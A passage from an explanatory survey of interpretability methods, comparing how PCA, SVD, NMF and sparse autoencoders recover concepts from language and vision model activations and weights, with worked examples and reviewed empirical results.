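The formula implies only that a rare concept will rank low. In GPT-2 Small, the concept might still have its own component at rank 400, which someone could find by computing all 768 components. Whether it has its own component depends on how far its variance is from that of its neighbours in the ranking.

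### When singular values are equal

If two singular values are equal, SVD determines the plane that their vectors span but not the vectors themselves. Any perpendicular pair in that plane is equally valid, and the software returns one of them.

Take three equally common concepts whose directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, with exactly one of them on each token:

φ₁ = (1, 0)

φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

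φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three vectors sum to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing and PCA gives the same result as SVD. The squares of the first coordinates sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, the squares of the second coordinates sum to 0 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. HHᵀ is therefore 1.5 times the identity, so every direction in the plane has the same variance.

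One valid answer is the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first component has values of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on the three concepts, so it looks like a feature for φ₁. The second has values of 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so it looks like a contrast between φ₂ and φ₃. Rotating the pair by 30° gives (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), which fit exactly as well. The first component now looks like a contrast between φ₁ and φ₃, and the second looks like a feature for φ₂. No answer gives more than one of the concepts its own component, because no two of them are at right angles.

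A small change in the text can break the tie. If φ₁ occurs on 34% of tokens and the others on 33% each, PCA returns φ₁ as its first component. If φ₂ occurs on 34% instead, PCA returns φ₂. A researcher who found a clean feature for one of the three concepts might conclude that the model treats that concept specially, when the corpus just contained slightly more of it.

Exact ties are unlikely in real activations, but near ties have much the same effect. Take two perpendicular concepts with variances of 0.009 and 0.008 that occur together on about a ninth of their tokens, which gives a covariance of roughly 0.001. The angle θ by which the components turn away from the concepts satisfies

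tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (difference in variance) = 0.002 / 0.001 = 2

so θ is about 32°, and each component is a substantial mixture. If the first concept had a variance of 0.16 instead, the same covariance would turn the components by less than half a degree. Barez and colleagues describe PCA as fast, stable and scalable. It is stable in the sense that rerunning it on the same data gives the same answer, but components with similar variances can change a good deal with a new sample of text. Rare concepts, whose variances are all small, are especially likely to be in this position.

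The same thing may happen with the days of the week. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cites earlier work that found the days arranged in a ring in language models. Seven equally common directions spaced evenly around a circle have equal variance in every direction of their plane, just like the three above. PCA could find the plane correctly, but its axes within the plane would be arbitrary. "Day of the week" would then fairly describe the two components together, and Monday would be a position on the ring.

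### Which limits apply to NMF

NMF factors need not be orthogonal, so overlapping concepts can each have an accurate factor. NMF also rules out most of the rotations that make SVD ambiguous, because they would produce negative amounts. It can still be ambiguous, because several cones may fit around the same data.

A decomposition can also have more factors than dimensions, but the squared error then gives no guidance on which factors to choose. The d coordinate axes already reconstruct any non-negative data with zero error, and in semi-NMF, d + 1 suitably placed factors can reconstruct any data at all. In the example with three concepts at 120°, semi-NMF with three factors can put one on each concept, but any three directions that surround the origin fit equally well. A penalty on the total amount resolves this case because, if all factors have length one, the total is smallest when each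 factor lies exactly on a concept. A sparse autoencoder with three features could find the same solution, because ReLU turns the −0.5 responses into zeros.

In practice people use far fewer factors than dimensions, and Barez and colleagues note that large NMF dictionaries are expensive to compute. The choice of k then does much of what the ranking by variance does in PCA. With no mean to subtract, leaving out a perpendicular concept adds pa² to the average squared error. This is 0.2 for the common concept in the table and 0.009 for the rare one at strength 3. Merging two related concepts costs even less. If two concepts like the rare one have a cosine of 0.5 and never occur together, replacing their two factors with the best single factor adds

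pa²(1 − c) = 0.001 × 9 × 0.5 = 0.0045

A factor for the common concept therefore reduces the error about 44 times as much as a factor that separates the pair. When k is small, the best solution will contain one factor for Monday-or-Tuesday instead of one for each day. A larger k can replace the merged factor with two specific ones, as in the dog and cat example, so a broad NMF factor is weaker evidence about the method than a broad singular vector.

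### What a complete set of components keeps

None of these arguments implies that PCA destroys information. All the components together form a rotated set of axes, and adding the pieces back gives the original activation exactly (after restoring the mean). A linear probe w also works as well on the components as on the activation, because

wᵀh = (wᵀu₁)(u₁ᵀh) + (wᵀu₂)(u₂ᵀh) + … + (wᵀu_d)(u_dᵀh)

In each term, the first factor is the weight that a probe on the components would use, and the second is the value of a component. If a probe can detect Monday in the activations of GPT-2 Small, a probe on the 768 components can detect it with the same accuracy. In the example with three concepts at 120°, the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) together always identify the concept, although φ₂ and φ₃ have the same value on the first.

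PCA can lose the separation between concepts. Recovering Monday then requires a weighted combination of many components, and finding the weights requires labels or some criterion other than variance. Discarding components does lose information. Keeping only 50 of the 768 components discards whatever part of each concept lies along the other 718, and for a rare concept this may be nearly all of it.

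The direction that best detects a concept can also differ from the direction along which the network stores it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, analyze this difference in image networks. They write an activation as αs + βd, where s is the concept's direction, α is how much of the concept is present, and d is a distractor that carries unrelated information. A detector w recovers α exactly if wᵀs = 1 and wᵀd = 0. If s = (1, 0) and d = (0.5, 0.87), then w has to be about (1, −0.58), which is 30° away from s. An orthogonal basis uses the same vector to store and detect a concept, so even a component that lies exactly on s would respond to the distractor. Doumanoglou and colleagues drop the orthogonality constraint of their earlier method and learn a pair of directions for each concept. These directions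 often score well above those from PCA and NMF on their measures of interpretability.

### Whether models use superposition

The argument from the number of components fails if models do not use superposition, because a model with fewer concepts than dimensions could store every concept at right angles to the rest. Cammarata disputes the original evidence for superposition in an October 2026 essay. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another well-known neuron responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word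 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate.

The essay's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily have called its inputs unrelated. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single thing.

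The reception was mixed. The same news summary quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who dismisses the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both may be right even if superposition is not the reason.

In the November 2026 work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a model can spread a fact over many neurons and still store it in a readable way.

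For activations inside an MLP layer, these findings change the argument considerably. The neurons are the coordinate axes, so they are orthogonal, and there are exactly as many of them as dimensions. If most neurons have one main function, an orthogonal basis can be fairly specific, and neither orthogonality nor the number of components forces PCA to be coarse there. PCA may still be coarse, because it mixes neurons that tend to fire together and ranks the results by variance. It may therefore rotate a readable set of axes into a less readable one.

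The neurons' level of detail is less certain. Tigges and colleagues report that another model, given a short description of a neuron, can distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A description as broad as "days of the week" could pass that test for a neuron that responds only to Monday, since random passages rarely mention any day.

The residual stream is different because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. This is partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also cites a method that breaks a model's weights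 into subcomponents and found fewer active ones in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, but they reach a similar view of the residual stream. They argue that even a perfect set of features would have to be written to and read from a space with too few dimensions, which would make unrelated features appear connected. The Anthropic team had earlier found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

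Readable neurons may even strengthen the argument from number in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the "John" neuron, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron writes a fixed vector into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so only a small fraction of the vectors can be at right angles to one another. If most of the vectors have clear meanings that stay the same from layer to layer, as Shone and Dunlap found, PCA on the residual stream could give separate components to at most 4,096 of those meanings.

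But the 458,752 neurons need not have 458,752 different meanings, since many of them may write nearly the same thing. The counts from inneratom-ai suggest a lot of repetition or cancellation. To keep its loss nearly unchanged, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token, or about 53 for each of the 5,376 dimensions in its residual stream. Superposition works only when few concepts are active at once, so the stream cannot be holding a separate, recoverable concept for each of those neurons. The number of concepts it does hold is unknown, and the argument from number depends on it.

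Hewitt questions an assumption that all of these arguments share, that each concept has a direction. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how large a multiple of it one adds, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Because these vectors were trained to behave this way, the result does not show that ordinary activations do. If some do, the label for a direction would be incomplete even when a method finds exactly the right direction, because the meaning would also depend on how much of it is present.

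## What people found by reading the factors of activations

The mathematics shows which directions a method favours, but someone has to read the factors to find out whether they mean anything. Researchers did this with word counts and small networks long before large language models existed. Most of the work dates from before 2025, and it covers very different models and texts. How narrow the factors are seems to depend on the data at least as much as on the method.

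### Word counts and a small network

Latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues introduced in 1990, applies SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It keeps a few hundred dimensions at most and compares words or documents by the angle between their reduced vectors. Two words that never appear in the same document can still have similar vectors if they appear with the same other words. In 1997, Landauer and Dumais applied the method to an encyclopaedia, keeping about 300 dimensions, and tested it on synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. It got about 64% right, roughly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

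Latent semantic analysis did not need readable dimensions to succeed. Deerwester and colleagues did not try to interpret them, and the angles between vectors would stay the same under any rotation. The method's success therefore shows that SVD can keep a good deal of meaning, but not that each singular vector stands for one concept.

Elman did read individual components. His 1991 network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word in artificial sentences such as "boy who boys chase chases boy". In his PCA of its hidden states, the second component separated singular subjects from plural ones throughout the relative clause, until the main verb. He plotted the first component against the eleventh to show how the network handled nested clauses, so a distinction that mattered for the grammar involved a component that ranked only eleventh by variance. These components are fairly specific,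 but the language had only about two dozen words, and Elman knew which distinctions to look for because he had written the grammar.

### PCA, K-means and NMF on images

Much of the later work on factors comes from computer vision, where researchers had relied on heat maps that mark the parts of an image that influenced a decision. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that these maps did little to help people understand a model in complex cases, partly because they don't show what the model detected in those parts. Factors offered a way to show this. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues applied NMF to the activations of InceptionV1 for one photograph at a time, treating each position in the image as a data point. This reduced hundreds of neurons to a handful of groups, each with a map of where it was active. Because each photograph was factored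 separately, the groups found in one may not reappear in another.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared three decompositions on the last layer of three image classifiers. They decomposed ten classes of image separately and averaged the results. To measure stability, they ran each method on several subsets of 1,000 images, matched up the factors, and measured how far the matched factors differed in direction. The results for one of the classifiers, ResNet50, were as follows:

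| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The methods ranked in the same order on the other two classifiers. K-means uses one factor per data point, so with k factors, a fraction 1 − 1/k of its amounts are zero. The figure of 0.95 therefore implies about 20 factors per class.

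PCA has the lowest error, as the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees, but its components change the most between subsets. This would be expected if many of them have similar variances. Some of the change may only be in sign, since a component that flips between subsets would look like a different one unless the comparison ignores sign. A more stable method also doesn't necessarily find finer factors. K-means is the most stable of the three, but it can assign only one concept to each image, and a broad factor may well be easier to recover from a small sample than a narrow one.

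There is less evidence on how readable the factors are. Fel and colleagues show the three most important factors each method found for the class "rabbit". They judge the NMF factors particularly easy to interpret and cite earlier studies with human participants in support. Their NMF factors for other classes are quite narrow. Those for "espresso" include foam and bubbles, latte art, and the handle of the cup, and those for "zucchini" include sliced zucchini and the spotted pattern on the skin.

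These factors are narrow partly because each decomposition covers only one class. Twenty factors for each of the thousand classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, would make 20,000 factors in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, so decomposing the classes separately avoids the limit on the number of components. But it doesn't help PCA with concepts that every image in a class shares, such as the head in pictures of dogs (Fel and colleagues' example).

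They also warn that a factor can describe the activations well without affecting the model's decision. Pictures of St Bernards often contain grass, for example, so a "grass" factor may help reconstruct the activations even if the classifier recognises the breed without it. They therefore estimate each factor's importance separately, by varying its amount and measuring how the output changes.

### Unexplained factors in a chess network

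AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it is a harder test of whether factors match human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues recorded its activations on 10,000 positions for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Each of the network's 20 blocks represents every square of the board as a vector of 256 non-negative numbers, so plain NMF applies. Treating each square as a data point gives a matrix with 256 rows and 640,000 columns per block. They used 36 factors for each block, or 720 in total.

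Some of the factors have a clear meaning. A narrow one in the first block marks diagonal moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. Related factors in later blocks cover longer moves, which makes sense because each layer can combine information only from adjacent squares. A factor in the third block gives a precise count of the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, but it doesn't distinguish between types of piece, so a reader could not tell from it whether a pawn or a queen was attacking. Another appears to mark good moves for the player whose turn it is, such as capturing an undefended queen.

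McGrath and colleagues selected these examples, but all 720 factors are online with 50 randomly chosen positions, so readers can check how typical the examples are. The paper reports that most of the factors in later layers remain unexplained, which is a substantial failure rate for a method meant to produce readable parts.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that some factors may be unexplained because the number of factors is wrong, because activations at a square no longer correspond to that square, or because the factors are too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers. The wrong number of factors is a plausible explanation, since 36 factors are few for 256 dimensions and may have to merge many concepts. Probes trained on labelled positions could predict many human concepts from the activations, often more accurately than from the board itself, so the unexplained factors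 do not show that the network lacks human concepts.

The team treats even the readable interpretations as provisional. These interpretations fit most of the positions shown, but the team considers an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

### Fine labels in BERT, and how well they fit

The narrowest factors in this early literature come from *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used a method different from plain NMF to decompose the 768-dimensional hidden states of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. They fitted one set of factors to all the layers together, allowed only non-negative amounts of each factor and penalised the total of these amounts. They typically used more factors than dimensions, which makes the method closer to a sparse autoencoder than to NMF with a small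 k. They also gave frequent words such as "the" less weight when updating the factors, which counteracts part of the bias towards common concepts.

One factor represents a single sense of a single word, "left" as a verb meaning "departed", which is much finer than a topic or a part of speech. In the input layer it responds to "left" in every sense, but by layer 4 the 1,000 tokens that activate it most are all the verb. Yun and colleagues tested it on a corpus with hand-annotated parts of speech, using only the factor's amount to decide whether each "left" was a verb. It had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, though it had a harder task because it has to label every word.

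Other factors respond to patterns of several words. One responds to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Yun and colleagues checked its 200 strongest examples at several layers. None were unit conversions at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% were at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Others respond to African names, to unfortunate events and to the opening of a biography. The last two are broad. For example, the factor for unfortunate events covers a broken foot, a fire and an outbreak of typhus.

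These percentages give the share of top examples that fit a label, but a label can fit every example and still be too broad. The appendix lists the 15 strongest examples for a number of factors, and one factor labelled "past tense" looks much narrower than its label. All 15 of its sentences are about a publication, critic, publisher or similar body that rates, describes or releases something, such as *Rolling Stone* ranking a song or Columbia Records releasing a single.

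A label can also be narrower than the factor it describes. Yun and colleagues label another factor as the noun "light", meaning what makes objects visible. Its top examples include a light-brown Volkswagen, a light-industrial building and a toy company called Early Light, so it seems to respond to the word in any sense, much like the SAE feature for the token "bank". Someone who read only the labels would mistake the "past tense" factor for a coarse one and the "light" factor for a fine one.

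Changing the text can reveal more about a factor than reading examples. Yun and colleagues did this with a factor they had labelled "consecutive adjectives", starting from a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

| Change to the sentence | Amount of the factor |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
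| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They take the results to confirm the label. But the neutral version activates the factor less than the shortened version does, even though it has more adjectives in a row. Since the factor's top examples also come largely from reviews, the factor may represent a critic's verdict as much as a grammatical pattern. People can mislabel other kinds of components, including those from ICA, in the same way.

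### From film reviews to a single word

NMF gave much broader factors on text classifiers. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added a ReLU near the output to make the activations non-negative, and cut the reviews into excerpts. With 20 factors, the three most important for negative reviews were "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". Those for positive reviews included "the favorite movie".

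These names add little to the verdict, but that is only weak evidence that NMF is coarse. The activations came from the end of a classifier that only had to choose between two answers, and it may have discarded finer distinctions by then. The choice of excerpts also limited the detail. Jourdan and colleagues decided against single words because they considered the meaning of a word or two too unfocused to explain anything, so a factor for a single sense of a word was unlikely to appear. They also acknowledge that they chose the names by hand and that another reader might choose differently.

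Jourdan and colleagues tested the method more formally on beer reviews. The model learned only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5, but annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews. For each aspect, the team picked the factor that best matched the annotations. With 20 factors, F1 was 69.4 for appearance, 48.4 for taste, 37.7 for aroma and 32.4 for palate. The taste factor covered 73% of the text annotated as being about taste, but only 36% of the text it covered was about taste. Even for categories this broad, most of the factors were mixtures. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the factors using the same annotations. Halving the number of factors to 10 lowered the average F1 only from 47 to 45.5.

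Reading examples cannot show whether the model uses a factor, but COCKATIEL provides some evidence that it does. When Jourdan and colleagues removed the film factors in order of estimated importance, the classifier's output changed faster than when they removed them in random order. This supports the ranking of the factors, but not their names.

Poché and colleagues tested factors and their names together by measuring how well they help predict a classifier's decisions. They gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the important factors and, in most versions of the test, some of the classifier's decisions. It then had to guess the classifier's decisions on new texts without further help. Across four datasets, which included film reviews and short biographies from ten occupations, NMF was the best method overall. SVD did better on several standard measures, but its factors were less useful for predicting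 the classifier's decisions. This is stronger evidence of readability than a few selected examples, because the descriptions had to be useful to a reader other than the researchers, though that reader was a language model. The test gives little evidence of how fine the factors are, because a factor for "the worst movie" is narrow enough to help guess whether a classifier will call a review negative.

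Restricting the data to a single word gave much finer factors. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh and colleagues (2024) studied DePALM, which connects an image encoder to the language model OPT-6.7B and writes captions for photographs. They collected the residual stream vectors for the word "dog" at one of the last layers, from 3,693 captions, and ran sparse semi-NMF on them with 20 factors. They interpreted each factor from the images that activated it most and the words it made most likely.

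One factor separated hot dogs from the animal. Others represented black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs running or playing, and dogs together with cats. Because every vector in the matrix was for "dog", the method did not need any factors to distinguish dogs from buses. Parekh and colleagues credit the restriction to one word with bringing out fine details. However, someone must choose the word first, and the factors for "dog" and "cat" come from separate decompositions, so the method does not connect a factor for black dogs to one for black cats. Methods that read the singular vectors of a model's weights do not require choosing any text.

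The team tested four of the "dog" factors on about 160 hand-labelled images, counting a factor as active when it exceeded half of its maximum. All the images that activated the hot dog factor showed hot dogs, and 93% of those that activated the black dog factor showed black dogs. The figure was 76% for the brown or orange dog factor and 50% for the bulldog factor, which also responded to toy dogs. The four are not a random sample of the 20, because the team already knew it had factors for these concepts. The test also does not measure how many black dogs the black dog factor missed.

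A comparison over 30 more nouns helps to show what the decomposition itself contributed. A separate model scored how well the words for the most active factor matched each test image, and the team measured how many words the factors shared.

| Method | Match between words and image | Words shared between factors |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.516 | – |
| PCA | 0.547 | 5% |
| Individual activations used as factors | 0.626 | 44% |
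| Semi-NMF | 0.631 | 16% |
| K-means | 0.637 | 45% |

PCA's components are distinct from one another, but their words fit the images little better than random ones. Semi-NMF matches the images well, but so do individual activations, which involve no decomposition. Semi-NMF's advantage is that its factors are more varied.

The 20 factors may also miss finer distinctions. Parekh and colleagues generally found 20 to be the smallest number that removed at least half of the reconstruction error, so much of the activations remained unexplained. In trials on "dog" and "cat" with up to 50 factors, the match with the images stayed high and the overlap between factors tended to fall, so the method could evidently find more than 20 distinct features.

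### The move to sparse autoencoders

Sharkey and colleagues noted that by 2025 researchers no longer used PCA, SVD and NMF as their main methods for language models. This change in use does not mean that anyone had shown the older methods to be coarser on the same activations.

One reason for the change was that SAEs scale better. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared the methods on four large vision models, training on up to 250 million tokens per pass through the data. At a given level of sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than semi-NMF or convex NMF, which builds each factor from a weighted average of data points. The comparison didn't measure whether the SAE features were also easier to read or finer. The paper also treats instability as a problem for SAEs, a weakness they share with NMF.

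## Singular vectors of the weights

Every decomposition so far required running the model on text to get activations. SVD also works on the model's weight matrices, which are fixed after training, so the result doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of text. It ranks directions by how strongly the matrix acts along them. A concept therefore doesn't rank low just because the chosen text seldom mentions it, though its rarity in the training data may have affected the weights.

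Most of this work starts with attention. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head has two matrices of interest. The query-key matrix determines how much attention one token pays to another. The output-value matrix, W, determines what the head copies from the attended token's vector h into the other token's residual stream. With the SVD of W, the copied vector is

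Wh = σ₁(v₁ᵀh)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀh)u₂ + …

The head multiplies the component of h along v₁ by σ₁ and outputs that much of u₁. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to the image-and-text model CLIP, describes one set of singular vectors as directions the head reads from and the other as directions it writes to.

In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, but each head passes information through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so W has at most 64 non-zero singular values. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads, for up to 24,576 pairs of directions. Directions from the same head are orthogonal, but those from different heads need not be. The limit on the number of components therefore applies to each head separately, and the heads together can supply far more directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

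### Reading a singular vector as a list of words

In 2022 two researchers tried an especially simple version of this on GPT-2 Medium:

1. Choose the output-value matrix of one head, or the input or output matrix of one MLP layer.
2. Compute its SVD and keep the singular vectors that have the same length as the residual stream.
3. Multiply one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final residual stream into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens.
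4. Read the tokens with the highest scores, then reverse the vector's sign and do the same again.

GPT-2 uses the same table of word vectors for its input and output, so reading both kinds of direction this way is reasonable. The tokens often formed recognisable groups, and a head's groups often shared a theme.

| Head | Common theme | Groups from individual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 10 | Writing and media | Writing, recordings, newspapers and journals, social media |
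| Layer 19, head 5 | Law | Lawsuits, prisons, insurance, marriage |
| Layer 22, head 3 | None apparent | Cold, rain, killing and the undead, dogs and other animals |

The two sides of a vector sometimes had opposite meanings, such as fire and ice. The first singular vector was usually uninformative and corresponded only to very common or very rare tokens. Brown, who had worked on a similar decomposition of image classifiers, replied that the top direction was less readable in those models too. In one network it tended to represent a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share.

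MLP layers had no single theme, but their vectors stayed readable further down the ranking than those of attention heads. By about the hundredth, they too were mostly unreadable. The method worked much less well on query-key matrices.

The researchers judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks to be highly interpretable. This is a much higher share than McGrath and colleagues reported for the later layers of the chess network, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers counted a vector as interpretable if its top tokens had something in common, without having to check when the model used it.

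### What the readable share measures

For a more careful count, the researchers labelled 40 vectors from each of the 24 MLP input matrices by hand, which took about six hours. A vector passed if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one meaning. They rejected vectors that clearly mixed several meanings, and usually those whose theme was too vague to name. The share that passed rose with depth, and most vectors failed in the layers up to about layer 5.

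Labelling 50 vectors by hand for every attention head in the model would have taken around 100 hours, so the researchers also automated the task. They gave GPT-3 a list of each vector's top tokens and asked it to name what the words had in common or answer that they had nothing in common. Because GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for random lists, they used a second prompt to ask it whether the proposed label was correct. This procedure accepted about 70–80% of the first 30 MLP vectors in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. The researchers warned that it was noisy and probably still accepted too many vectors. In their hand labels, vectors in the middle of the ranking were the easiest to interpret, but the automated labels did not show this pattern.

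The count reveals little about how coarse the vectors are, because the prompts allowed broad labels. One worked example given to GPT-3 listed words such as "puppy", "kittens" and "veterinarian", with the answer that most of them relate to animals. A vector for animals in general, one for pets and one for dogs could all pass with that label.

A list of top tokens may also describe only part of a vector. The researchers built a search tool that turns a set of words into a direction and looks for similar singular vectors. When they gave it a vector's own top tokens, the direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that vector, which means it captured about a quarter of the vector's squared length. Some of this loss comes from converting the words into a direction.

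As a control, they applied the method to matrices of random numbers and found no meaningful groups. This rules out chance as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the singular vectors are more meaningful than other directions in the head's output space. If a head's output mostly relates to law, almost any direction in that space may favour legal words. A fairer control would rotate the singular vectors within the space and check whether the groups became less distinct.

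### Deleting one vector

Removing a singular vector from a matrix takes a single subtraction:

W′ = W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The researchers deleted the "fire" vector from head 3 of layer 22, left the rest of the decomposition unchanged, and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other vectors from the same head. Deleting the "ice" vector raised that log-probability.

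This is better evidence than the token lists because it shows that the vectors have separate effects on the output. But the test word came from the list used to name the vector, and a head this close to the output affects the scores fairly directly. The edits also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which the researchers attributed to other heads and layers performing similar functions.

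### When singular vectors match concepts

Critics of the 2022 work raised both of the general problems with SVD: vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable, and there can be no more vectors than the rank of the matrix. A small example shows what the first problem means for weights. Suppose a head responds to concept a₁ by writing b₁, and to concept a₂ by writing b₂, with strengths s₁ and s₂:

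W = s₁b₁a₁ᵀ + s₂b₂a₂ᵀ

Let all four directions have length one, with b₁ and b₂ at right angles. The directions that SVD finds on the writing side depend on the strengths and on the overlap between a₁ and a₂.

| Cosine of a₁ and a₂ | Strengths | Writing directions from SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | b₁ and b₂ |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | Any perpendicular pair in their plane |
| 0.5 | 1 and 1 | The sum and the difference of b₁ and b₂ |
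| 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.96b₁ + 0.29b₂ and 0.96b₂ − 0.29b₁ |

SVD recovers the head's two operations exactly only when the concepts are at right angles and their strengths differ.

The criticism about stability began with a plot in which nearly all of one head's singular values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. If so, the singular vectors for the values near 10 would be almost arbitrary. One of the researchers replied that the plot was misleading and that the 64 meaningful values decline roughly exponentially to about 0.6. This only partly answers the objection, because if the values start near 10, each is on average about 4% smaller than the one before, so a modest change to the weights could still mix neighbouring vectors.

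Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why the vectors should match concepts at all. They trained a small artificial model that has to store features and also learn a query-key matrix that attends to particular pairs of them. When only one pair mattered, the trained matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. Their theorem gives the top singular vector as proportional to

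(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

where the columns of X are all the features and x₁ is the one that matters. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. Otherwise the vector tilts away from directions crowded with other features.

With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that mattered, all 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors. They had become orthogonal to one another during training, apparently because this reduced interference. If real heads behave this way, orthogonality may be less of a distortion inside a head than in the residual stream as a whole. The experiment also gave every pair a different strength, which avoids ties.

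The features of a real model aren't known in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, only a few of them should account for a head's attention to a given token. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had linked certain heads in Pythia-160M, a small open model, to this task, and one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention of these heads. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the effect, so they are a better set of axes than an arbitrary one, at least for query-key matrices. But the test doesn't establish what each vector represents, because a head that used one direction for all names would pass it as easily as a head with a direction for "Mary".

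The objection about rank is harder to answer. A head in GPT-2 has only 64 pairs of singular vectors, even if it deals with 200 concepts. When Franco and colleagues gave their artificial head more pairs of features than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still matched features, but the least important features seemed to share a pair of singular vectors. Narrow or unusual concepts are probably the most likely to be mixed in this way. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) instead learned the pieces of the weights by training, and recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy model.

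### Finer than a head

Earlier research on how models perform particular tasks usually treated a whole head or MLP layer as one unit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) divided these units into singular directions and called the result more fine-grained. They decomposed the query-key, output-value, MLP input and MLP output matrices of GPT-2 Small, and gave each direction a mask value m between 0 and 1. At m = 1, a direction works normally. At m = 0, a direction in the output-value or MLP matrices receives activations from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer, so it no longer carries useful information about the original prompt. A direction in the query-key matrices is removed at m = 0.

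Training adjusts only the mask values, and minimises

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions, p_M, are from the original predictions, p. The second term favours switching directions off. The three tasks were the Mary and John task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year so that a period ends after it begins.

| Task | Directions switched off | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
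|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 91.3% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Years | 95.2% | – | 0.33 |

The model still performs the first two tasks quite well with most directions removed. Exact match is low for years, but many years are valid answers, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong. The learned masks also preserved the predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did, so the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters for a task.

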